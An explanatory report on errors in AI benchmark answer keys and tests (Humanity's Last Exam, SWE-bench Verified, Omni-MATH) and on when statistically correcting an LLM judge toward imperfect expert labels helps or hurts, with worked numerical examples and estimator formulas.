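The changelog for version 2 does not sort its 135 corrections by these kinds of error. The 42% is the share of problems with any fault, so the share on which a model was right and the expert's answer was wrong must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Epoch AI could estimate that smaller share by regrading the models' old answers to every problem whose wording did not change, then counting the problems on which a new reference answer changed a model's grade from wrong to right.

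### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organizers wanted questions that models could not answer, so they kept a short-answer question for review only if every model they tried got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered it correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Reviewers with graduate degrees then read these questions, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if it would take more than five minutes.

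*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its agent Crow and independent experts in 2025 to check the exam's answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

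The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes several of FutureHouse's examples. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson. Only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, and it is predicted to be a solid. The evidence against the key is weaker for a question about snakeflies. The key says the adults have been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find such a record, but that does not prove that none exists.

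In response, the organizers, Phan and colleagues, had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When the organizers counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. For the whole public set, they estimate 15.4%, based on an audit in which the question writers could reply to objections.

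Phan and colleagues have a good argument for using several reviewers. In some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, which a literature search may not find. But an author defending an answer is not impartial, and the organizers had an interest in a low figure, just as a company that sells research agents might benefit from a high one. Even by the organizers' figure, nearly one answer in five in these subjects is in doubt. However, neither review compared the disputed answers with the tested models' answers, so neither shows how often a model had been right.

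### The same models on a corrected exam

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later review, did test the same models before and after correction. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba had outside experts examine all 2,500 questions, while several models made eight attempts at each one. The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for faulty questions, and a third made the final decision. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 whose validity the reviewers could not determine.

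These counts overstate the number of wrong answers because some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The last two columns of the table cover only text questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions: original | All questions: revised | Repaired questions: original | Repaired questions: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
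| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the repaired ones, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions had faulty wording or a faulty answer. Correcting them raised each model's overall score by 8 to 12 points and left the ranking of these five models unchanged, as with FrontierMath.

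About 70% of the faulty answers in chemistry, and 97% in biology and medicine, were incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. So a good part of the rise in scores probably comes from models that had been right. But some of the repaired questions were also reworded, and Zhai and colleagues do not report scores for those questions separately.

Some of the "incorrect" answers are also open to argument. One question is about a method in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece, and how often the second model should accept if the two are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. The reviewers changed this to always, which is what the theory implies. The original answer is correct for a real computer, so whether it was a mistake depends on whether the question was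 about the algorithm in theory or in practice.

### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks usually use tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix problems in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests for that task. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench to remove tasks that were impossible to complete.

In 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives its reasons. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected working code. For instance, a test might require a particular function name that the task description never mentions. The commentary site Useful Machines says 138 tasks were audited and describes the 59.4% as including faults in the task descriptions, so the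 tests may not have rejected working code in every case.

The percentages imply that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If no model could pass any of the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which would make sense if models were approaching that limit.

Running code is good evidence of whether it works, but someone still has to decide whether it does what the task required. OpenAI also had a reason to blame the tests, because some of the failures it examined were its own model's. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its later audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, reached a similar result, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

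### A weak judge and a stronger one

Ballon and colleagues mainly studied errors in grading. They revised Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, to make Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647 of them, or 14.6%. Many edits fixed formatting or restored missing information, and the researchers did not systematically check the reference answers, so the 14.6% is not the share of wrong answers. They also marked 247 problems as unsuitable for automatic grading, some because they required a proof and others because they referred to a missing picture. For 28 of the problems with a missing picture, GPT-5 answered that it could not solve them without it, and GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, marked all 28 responses wrong.

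On the remaining 4,181 problems, the researchers graded models' answers with two judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, an older and smaller model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained to compare answers with the key. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disputes. In 14, the problem or its key was at fault. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it could not tell whether two expressions were equal. In one case it rejected an answer that differed from the key only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

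Since the judges disagreed on 8% of the answers, this makes GPT-5 mini more than 6 percentage points more accurate than Omni-Judge, excluding disputes caused by faulty problems. On harder cases, the mathematicians consulted a group of models that included GPT-5, whose answers were in question. But they could verify for themselves whether two formulas are equal.

This result shows what would happen if an evaluator used a weak judge as the reference. Adjusting GPT-5 mini's grades to match Omni-Judge's would replace mostly correct grades with mostly incorrect ones wherever the two differed. The result does not show that experts erred, because both judges are models and the experts decided which one was right.

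The change in average score would depend on which model's answers the judges were grading. GPT-5 received nearly the same overall score from both judges despite the 338 disputes, so Omni-Judge must have wrongly accepted about as many of GPT-5's answers as it wrongly rejected. For other models, the errors were mostly in one direction. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge gave one model a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did.

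A more capable judge will still reproduce an answer key's mistakes if it follows the key faithfully. In the dispute over pairs of whole numbers, GPT-5 mini, the stronger judge, had instructions to treat the key as correct, so it marked GPT-5's correct answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, though for the wrong reasons.

### How selection affects the errors people find

Wrong keys are more common in benchmarks that accept only questions models fail. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. Models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so the filter rejects those 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps the 50 questions with wrong keys, unless a model happens to make the same mistake. If all 50 stay, the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240). For Humanity's Last Exam, the organizers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions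 got past the models. FutureHouse blames this filter for the errors it found.

The scores on the corrected exam fit this explanation. Every model whose scores Zhai and colleagues report did better on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% on the whole exam. The filter would produce this gap, because an easy question could get into the exam only if something was wrong with it. The repairs may also have favored the models, since the reviewers could see the models' attempts.

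The high error rates in these benchmarks therefore do not measure how often experts are wrong in general. An evaluator should expect fewer mistakes from experts who grade a random sample of ordinary answers, because that sample was not selected for expert mistakes.

Audits are also selective. OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it cannot reveal tests that are too lenient on the tasks models pass. Like any review that covers only disputed answers, the audit doesn't check answers already marked correct, so it can only raise a model's score.

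Some errors do help models. One Omni-MATH question asks for the smallest positive whole number that does not appear in any problem at a particular 2023 competition. Nobody could work that out without the competition papers, yet GPT-5 answered correctly, which suggests it had seen them in training. Ballon and colleagues found this question because they read every question, including those that models got right.

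A model that has seen an answer key may repeat the key's mistakes and get credit for them. This is a possible concern with FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to most of the problems. Epoch AI withholds the other solutions from OpenAI, along with the problems themselves in Tier 4, and compares models' scores on the two sets. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the rest, but on Tier 4 it scored 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

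Without such a leak, a model is unlikely to match a wrong 12-digit answer by chance. It could still make the same mistake as the mathematician, and an AI reviewer might then miss the error too. Chance agreement is a bigger problem in multiple-choice tests, and about a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice. Before the repairs, models already got credit on 8% to 20% of the exam's faulty questions. Some of these answers may have been right despite a fault in the question's wording, while others may have matched an error in the key.

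## What does correction toward experts do to a judge that is better than they are?

Correction toward experts replaces the judge's systematic error with the experts'. If the experts' average is further from the truth than the judge's, the corrected estimate is worse than the raw one, and collecting more expert labels does not fix this. But a judge that is right more often than the experts can still have an average further from the truth than theirs, and in that case correction helps.

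### Why the judge's quality drops out

Let bias mean a reported share minus the correct share. The judge's share is then the correct share plus the judge's bias, and the experts' share is the correct share plus the experts' bias. As a random anchor grows, the rectifier settles at the difference between these shares, which is the experts' bias minus the judge's bias. Adding it to the judge's share gives

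correct share + judge's bias + (experts' bias − judge's bias) = correct share + experts' bias

The judge's bias cancels, whatever its size, and the experts' bias remains in full.

Suppose that 80% of a set of 100,000 answers are correct. Experts mislabel 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge mislabels 5% of each, and its errors are independent of theirs. Out of every 100 answers, the experts accept 72 of the 80 correct ones and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so they report 74%. The judge accepts 76 and 1, so it reports 77%. Both figures are too low because most answers are correct, so wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the general formula:

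experts' bias = false acceptance rate × share of wrong answers − false rejection rate × share of correct answers

Here that is 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.80, or −6 points. The judge's bias is −3 points. A typical anchor of 200 answers looks like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 137 | 11 | 148 |
| Experts reject | 17 | 35 | 52 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

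The rectifier is (11 − 17)/200, or −3 points, which lowers the estimate from 77% to 74%. The judge was right in about 19 of the 28 disputes. In about 15 of the 17 disputes that lower the estimate, the experts rejected a correct answer, but the calculation treats all 17 as cases where the judge was too lenient.

The corrected share would also be 74% with a perfect judge, because the uncorrected share would be 80% and the rectifier would be −6 points. Even with a useless judge that accepted everything, a rectifier of −26 points would bring the share down from 100% to 74%.

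Weighting the judge by λ doesn't change this, because λ multiplies the gap between the judge's average on the large set and its average on the anchor. That gap shrinks toward zero as the anchor grows, so λ affects only the estimate's precision. The best λ here is about 0.65, which reduces the standard error from 2.6 points to 2.4 with 200 labels.

The correction through sensitivity and specificity also gives 74%. It puts the judge's specificity at 67%, because the judge accepted 17 of the 52 answers that the experts rejected, but the true figure is 95%. The new chlamydia tests looked unspecific for the same reason.

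Expert errors can do more damage when an evaluator reuses an anchor. The sensitivity and specificity formula normally works even if the anchor's mix of correct and wrong answers differs from the large set's. This is no longer true if the experts err, because the measured rates then depend on the anchor's mix.

Suppose the evaluator applies the rates from this anchor to a second model, which answers 50% of questions correctly. The judge and the experts would both correctly report 50%, but the formula, with a specificity of 67% and a sensitivity of 93%, turns the judge's 50% into 29%. An anchor drawn from the second model's answers would have given 86% for both rates. Fiedler recommends comparing Youden's J across models before sharing a calibration. Here J is 0.60 for the first model and 0.72 for the second, although the judge's true error rates are the same for both.

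### More labels around the wrong value

With 200 expert labels, the corrected share of 74% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a typical 95% interval runs from 69% to 79%, just below the correct share of 80%. The table shows how often such intervals would contain 80% if we drew the anchor many times.

| Expert labels | Margin of error (points) | Intervals that contain the correct share |
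|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.3 | 79% |
| 200 | 5.2 | 38% |
| 500 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% |

The smallest anchor does best only because its intervals are wide. As the evaluator collects more labels, the interval converges on 74%.

The judge's raw share isn't trustworthy either. Its interval, 77% plus or minus 0.3 points, allows only for chance in the choice of the 100,000 answers and would almost never contain 80%. But as a single estimate, the raw share is usually closer to 80% than the corrected share is. With 200 labels, the corrected share would be closer for only about 13% of random anchors.

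The usual tests of correction methods can't detect this problem. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested correction on six machine-translation datasets in which people had scored every translation. They treated the average difference between two systems' human scores as the true value, hid most of the human scores, and checked how often the intervals contained that value. Uncorrected intervals from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained it about 30% of the time, and corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

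This shows that a small sample of human scores can substitute for the full set. The example above would pass the same test, since 95% of its intervals contain 74%. The choice of target is defensible for translation, because Gao and colleagues regard translation quality as inherently subjective. It would not be defensible for the divisibility problem in Omni-MATH, because the answer key left out a valid pair of numbers.

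### How agreement scores a better judge

Evaluators often choose a judge by its rate of agreement with the experts. The judge in the example agrees with them on 86% of the answers. The table compares it with a perfect judge and with a judge that copies every expert label, including the wrong ones. The last column gives the factor by which each judge multiplies the value of the expert labels.

| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with experts | Raw share | Corrected share | Label multiplier |
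|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 95% | 86% | 77% | 74% | 1.6 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 90% | 80% | 74% | 2.1 |
| Copier | 90% | 100% | 74% | 74% | Unlimited |

The copier is the least accurate of the three but has the highest agreement score. On yes-or-no items, a judge that agrees with the experts more often than the experts are right must share some of their mistakes. If the experts are 90% accurate and a judge agrees with them 96% of the time, they share mistakes on at least 6% of the items.

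Agreement also depends on which mistakes a judge makes. A judge that is 95% accurate could agree with these experts on as few as 85% of items, if it never errs where they do, or as many as 95%, if it errs only where they do. It can therefore agree with them 5 percentage points more often than a perfect judge would.

The review of HaluEval in *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that only 88.3% of the original labels were right, so even a perfectly accurate judge would have matched only 88.3% of them. GPT-6 was 98.3% accurate but matched just 86.7%. A judge that matched 90% would have looked better than GPT-6, but it would have had to repeat some of the dataset's errors.

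How much correction toward experts harms a better judge depends on whether the experts' errors are predictable. If all the errors were random slips, such as a tired expert clicking the wrong box, no judge could predict them. A perfect judge would then have the highest expected agreement with the experts, and choosing judges by agreement would favor accuracy. But a model can learn a mistaken rule that experts apply consistently. Training on their labels rewards a judge for learning the rule, and testing on more labels from the same experts rewards it for applying the rule. This probably happened to DeBERTa, the small model that fell from second place to eighth when Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels.

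Even random expert errors make the better judge's lead look smaller. Suppose one judge is 95% accurate and another 85%, and the experts mislabel 10% of items, independently of both judges. The judges then agree with the expert labels 86% and 78% of the time, so the lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. An umpire that decides 90% of disputes correctly would shrink it by the same factor. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports an effect in this direction. When a human reviewed the disputed items, GPT-6's lead over the cheaper judge JEV was 1.7 points larger than under the benchmark labels in one comparison and 3.3 points larger in another.

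High agreement can also come from better judgment. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests whether models agree with three human annotators about as much as the annotators agree with one another. It calls models with unusually high agreement "super-consistent", and warns that its benchmark cannot show whether this reflects greater capability or less nuance. Two experts who each make independent errors on 10% of items agree with one another on 82%. The 95%-accurate judge agrees with each of them on 86%, so its agreement would be unusually high because it is right more often. A judge that had learned a mistake common to all three annotators would also have unusually high agreement.

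### What label savings measure

The label multiplier in the table is

1 / (1 − squared correlation between judge labels and expert labels)

when the judge has graded a very large set. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when both kinds of label are yes or no and the method uses nothing but the labels. The squared correlation is 0.39 for the independent judge and 0.53 for the perfect one. With the perfect judge, 200 expert labels give an estimate as precise as about 430 would give on their own. The perfect judge isn't worth more because it does not predict the experts' errors, which remain as noise. The copier predicts them all, so its grades on 100,000 answers are as good as 100,000 expert labels, and equally biased.

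Gao and colleagues propose ranking automatic metrics by the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences, calculated for each pair of translation systems and averaged over all pairs. A result of 0.4 means the metric saves about 40% of the human annotation. They say the figure should not be read as agreement, because squaring removes the sign. A metric that always reversed the human scores would save as much annotation as one that copied them.

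This is a sensible way to choose a metric for estimating the human average cheaply, but if the aim is to find out which answers are right, it has the same weakness as agreement and would rank the copier first. Gao and colleagues also simplify their model by leaving out disagreement between annotators.

An accurate judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed, even when every reference label is true. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, treating the benchmark's multiple-choice key as the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5, but correcting its verdicts using sensitivity and specificity would take four times as many human labels as grading a random sample directly. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when it judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and the same correction would take about 31% fewer labels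 than direct grading. The correction reduced the number of labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models. When most answers are correct, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly everything, but its verdicts then do little to identify the wrong answers.

### When a weaker labeler reverses the ranking

Dorner and colleagues prove a more extreme result about grading with imperfect labels. In their Proposition 1, one classifier labels a set of yes-or-no questions, and the other classifiers are right on every question it gets right and on some others too. Grading these better classifiers by its labels ranks them in exactly the reverse of their true order.

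The proof takes a few steps. Where the labeler is right, every better classifier is also right and gets the mark. Where the labeler is wrong, a better classifier gets the mark only if it is wrong too. Since all of its errors fall on questions the labeler also got wrong,

measured score = labeler's accuracy + classifier's error rate

Every mistake that a classifier corrects therefore costs it a mark.

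The labeler in the proposition is a model, but the proof also works for experts. Suppose experts write an answer key that is 90% right, and three models are right wherever the key is right. Models that are 92%, 95% and 99% accurate will agree with the key 98%, 95% and 91% of the time. Correction can't restore the order, because it gives an unbiased estimate of these reversed scores. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the key would therefore select the least accurate of the three.

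Dorner and colleagues illustrate the reversal with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the key for grading Claude Sonnet and several fictitious models, made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. In a more realistic test, they graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard against Llama-3 70B's answers. This badly distorted the ranking but did not fully reverse it.

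The result depends on how the errors are distributed. In another experiment, a simulated judge gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and it still ranked the models almost perfectly. With random errors, a more accurate model still matches the answer key more often.

Whether experts are closer to the strict case or the random one depends on the task. A judge is strictly better than the experts if it never loses a dispute. GPT-6 came close to this in the HaluEval review, where it lost at most 4 of 32 disputes, although the labels there did not come from experts. The models in the blind review by Nahum and colleagues were far from it, losing more than half of their disputes. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that the more accurate of two real classifiers tends to be right on nearly all the items the other gets right. That evidence is about pairs of models,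 and people may make different mistakes from models.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues derive their limit on label savings from a bound on the squared correlation. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, the squared correlation is at most one half, so the label multiplier is at most 2.

For example, suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and the judge is also 95% accurate. In the most favorable case, the judge rejects all 5 wrong answers in every 100, along with 5 correct ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The multiplier here is 1.9, and it approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%.

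The limit is higher for better judges. If the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the multiplier is at most 4. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

The theorem assumes the reference labels are correct. The copier matches every reference label, so its label multiplier is unlimited, but some of those labels are wrong and it is only 90% accurate. That makes it less accurate than a model that answers 92% of questions correctly. This doesn't contradict the proof, which defines the judge's accuracy as agreement with the reference labels. But an evaluator who sees a multiplier well above 2 when judging a very strong model should consider whether the judge has learned to imitate the experts.

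The theorem also applies when experts are the judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that it covers any imperfect evaluator, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers. If the experts are less accurate than the model they grade, no amount of their labels can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### When the experts' errors cancel

Now suppose that half of the answers are correct. The experts still mislabel 10% of each kind, so in every 100 answers they wrongly reject 5 and wrongly accept 5. These errors cancel, so the experts' average is 50%, which is right. The judge again errs on 5 answers in every 100, but all 5 are wrong answers that it accepts. Its average is 55%, and correction toward the experts brings it back to 50%.

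Like the judge in the first example, this one is 95% accurate and agrees with the experts on 86% of the answers. In an anchor of 200 answers, it would again disagree with them on 28 and be right on 19 of those, if the errors are independent. Yet correction adds 3 points of error in the first example and removes 5 in the second.

Accuracy depends on the total number of errors, and bias depends on the difference between the two kinds:

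accuracy = 1 − (false acceptances + false rejections) / all items

bias = (false acceptances − false rejections) / all items

To show whether to correct the model toward the experts, a review of their disputes therefore has to report both which side was right and whether each side's errors were acceptances or rejections.

The re-annotated datasets show both patterns. Nahum and colleagues found errors that mostly canceled out across their four datasets, while the errors in HaluEval shifted the average by about 10 points. GPT-6's share was within 2 points of the corrected share, so correcting GPT-6 toward the original labels would have made it much worse.

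Correction can work very well even with poor labels if the human errors nearly cancel. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* simulates 50,000 items, about 43% of which truly belong to the category. In its three scenarios, an automated classifier's raw estimate of that share was off by 9, 6 and 14 percentage points. Correcting it toward the majority label of two unreliable coders reduced the average error to between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

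The nominal 95% confidence intervals were less successful. They contained the true share in 82%, 57% and 43% of runs, because the estimates varied more between runs than the intervals allowed for. This would happen if the simulated coders leaned in different directions in different runs.

Errors that cancel in an average may not cancel in a comparison. Suppose 80% of the answers in one group are correct and 50% in another. Experts who mislabel 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones would report 74% and 50%, shrinking the difference from 30 points to 24. Regressions have the same problem. In the simulations above, the true slope was 1, but the raw classifier and every method that treated the coders' labels as true underestimated it by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of their intervals contained the true value.

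The researchers then repeated the test on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks. They estimated how attacks varied with whether the writer was logged in. A separate panel of crowdworkers provided the reference slope, which was −1.42. The raw classifier's estimate was off by 0.39. Correcting it toward two workers' majority label reduced the error to 0.33, but again no interval contained the reference value.

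### When correction helps

A fair comparison of the raw and corrected estimates has to include chance as well as bias, because the rectifier rests on a small sample. A standard measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the sampling variance. Correction improves the estimate, on average, when

experts' bias² + variance of the corrected share < judge's bias² + variance of the judge's share

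The last term is tiny when the judge has graded 100,000 answers. The table applies the condition to three judges, each corrected toward the same experts with 200 labels. The third is the lenient judge introduced earlier, which accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones. Typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and every column except the first is in percentage points.

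| Judge and share of correct answers | Judge's bias | Experts' bias | Typical error, raw | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, errs both ways; 80% correct | −3 | −6 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 95% accurate, only accepts too much; 50% correct | +5 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Lenient; 80% correct | +11.8 | −6 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Correction was designed for cases like the lenient judge. The experts make large errors, but the judge makes larger ones, and correction almost halves the typical error.

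The condition can also be written as a minimum number of expert labels. If we ignore the small variance of the judge's share, correction helps when the judge's bias is larger than the experts' and

number of labels > (dispute rate − (judge's bias − experts' bias)²) / (judge's bias² − experts' bias²)

In the second row of the table, correction breaks even at 0.1375/0.0025, or 55 labels. With fewer labels, the raw 55% is the better estimate on average, even though the experts are unbiased. If the judge is 3 points too high, the experts are 2 points too high, and they disagree on 14% of items, correction needs about 280 labels to break even. If the experts' bias is at least as large as the judge's, correction won't break even with any number of labels.

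Researchers have long known that correction can make an estimate worse by adding random error. Fiedler cites Greiner (2003), who showed that correcting a screening test using its sensitivity and specificity can give a higher mean squared error than leaving it alone. Lee and colleagues prove, however, that correction reduces bias for a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, once the anchor is large enough. By their formula, about 30 labels are enough for a judge that is right only 60% of the time. Their proof treats the human labels as the truth, so the experts have zero bias by definition.

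The effect of a different kind of correction also depends on the judge's bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that prefer elaborate answers. They built answers of known quality from true and false statements and asked 15 models to compare them in pairs. They then used a statistical model to remove the part of each answer's score that correlated with elaboration. For five cheap, biased judges, this raised the share of the truly best answers among the top five by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for the leading models, because they had little of this bias to remove. For a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%.

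Xu and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward elaboration. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave them no information about how to separate the two. An expert anchor leaves a similar ambiguity, because the rectifier measures only the difference between the judge's bias and the experts' bias. A rectifier of −3 points could mean that the judge is 3 points too high and the experts are right. It could equally mean, as in the main example, that the judge is 3 points too low and the experts are 6 points too low. The judge's average and the experts' average look the same in both cases, but correction removes the whole error in the first and doubles it in the second.

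## How can an estimate allow for a judge that may be better than its anchor?

The rectifier can't show whether the judge is too lenient or the experts are too strict. To find out, an evaluator needs either better labels for some items or an assumption about how the judge and the experts make mistakes. The evaluator can also stop correcting the judge and instead test whether it is at least as good an annotator as the individual experts.

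### What agreement cannot show

When a judge and an expert each give a yes-or-no label to the same items, each item has four possible results: both accept, both reject, only the expert accepts, or only the judge accepts. The proportions of these results add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the correct share, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the expert's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge and the expert may also make the same mistakes, there are two more unknowns, the rates of shared mistakes on correct answers and on wrong answers, for a total of seven.

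Very different explanations can therefore fit the same data exactly. In the main example of an anchor of 200 answers, the experts and the judge both accept 137 and both reject 35. The experts alone accept 11, and the judge alone accepts 17. Each row of this table would produce those numbers:

| Explanation | Correct share | Experts' accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts never err | 74% | 100% | 86% |
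| The judge never errs | 77% | 86% | 100% |
| Both err, independently | 80% | 90% | 95% |

A larger anchor would measure the four proportions more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit. We do know that the two error rates add up to at least 14%, because 14% of the items are in dispute and one side is wrong in each dispute. Either side could be more accurate, but by no more than 14 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* makes the same point about having a single human label per answer, which generally isn't enough to determine how many answers are correct unless we know how reliable the humans are.

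A more detailed model of the judge doesn't help if it still treats the human labels as true. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and allow only error rates that the human labels make plausible. This steadies the estimates when human labels are scarce. With the anchor above, however, their usual range for the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers would be about 26% to 41%, while the true rate is 5%.

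### Reviewing the anchor

Suppose the evaluator has a perfect umpire decide the 28 disputes in this anchor. On average, the judge will be right in 19 and the experts in 9. Replacing the experts' labels with the umpire's decisions raises the share of accepted answers from 74% to 79.7%, compared with the true 80%. The remaining gap comes from the one item, on average, that both the judge and the experts got wrong.

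The review also changes the sign of the rectifier. With the old labels it was −3 points, which moved the judge's 77% further from the truth, and with the new labels it is +2.7 points. The standard error of the corrected share falls from 2.6 points to 1.5, because the judge now differs from the anchor on 9 items instead of 28.

This works so well only because the errors are independent. Suppose the experts are still 90% accurate and the judge 95%, but both are wrong on 4% of the items.

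| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 28 | 14 |
| Disputes the judge wins | 19 | 12 |
| Items both get wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Share accepted after review | 79.7% | 77.6% |

The labels are less accurate after the review when the judge wins 12 of 14 disputes than when it wins 19 of 28, even though the first record looks more impressive. Reviewing only the disputes leaves the 8 shared errors in place. Because most of the answers are correct, about 6 of these errors are correct answers that both sides rejected and only about 2 are wrong answers that both accepted, so they also shift the average.

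A random sample of about 58 of the 186 agreed items would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. Starting with the 42 answers that both sides rejected would be more efficient, since about 15% of those are errors, compared with 1% of the 144 that both accepted. Reviewing all 42 would raise the estimate to 80.8%. Reviewers could then estimate the small remaining excess from a random sample of the answers that both sides accepted.

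### An estimator with two corrections

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* generalizes this kind of partial review. The judge scores every item, and people label a random sample of the items (two people per item in the study's tests). A more careful expert or panel then adjudicates a random sample of the human-labeled items. The method applies the correction formula of Egami and colleagues twice, first to the human labels and then to the judge's.

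The first correction covers the items that people labeled:

improved human label = first prediction + (V/ρ) × (adjudicated label − first prediction)

The first prediction estimates what the adjudicator would say, using the judge's score, the human labels and other features of the item. V is 1 if someone adjudicated the item and 0 if not, and ρ is the probability that the researcher selected it for adjudication.

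The second correction covers every item:

final label = second prediction + (R/π) × (improved human label − second prediction)

The second prediction also estimates the adjudicated label, but uses only information available for every item, such as the judge's score. R and π are defined like V and ρ, but for human labeling.

For example, suppose people label 10% of the answers and experts adjudicate 25% of those. For one labelled answer, the second prediction, based on the judge's score, is 0.7. The first prediction is higher, at 0.9, because both people accept the answer. If nobody adjudicates it, the improved human label stays at 0.9 and the final label is 0.7 + 10 × 0.2, or 2.7. If an adjudicator rejects it, the improved human label is 0.9 − 4 × 0.9, or −2.7, and the final label is 0.7 − 10 × 3.4, or −33.3. These values are not meaningful for a single answer, but over many random selections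 their average is an unbiased estimate of the share of answers that the adjudicators would accept.

Inaccurate predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The method also allows for a judge that is better than the ordinary human labels, because it uses both only to predict the adjudicated label. If the judge matches the adjudicators more often than the people do, the first prediction can be fitted to rely on the judge's labels.

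The simplest alternative to the two-step method is to ignore the ordinary human labels and correct the judge with only the adjudicated ones. In simulations with 50,000 items, the two-step method's typical error in estimating a regression slope was 17% lower than the simpler method's in the easiest scenario and 10% lower in a more realistic one. The two methods were almost equal in the hardest scenario, where the human labels added little information because the judge was weak, the labels were poor and experts adjudicated only a tenth of them. On the Wikipedia comments about personal attacks, the two-step method's error was 15% lower.

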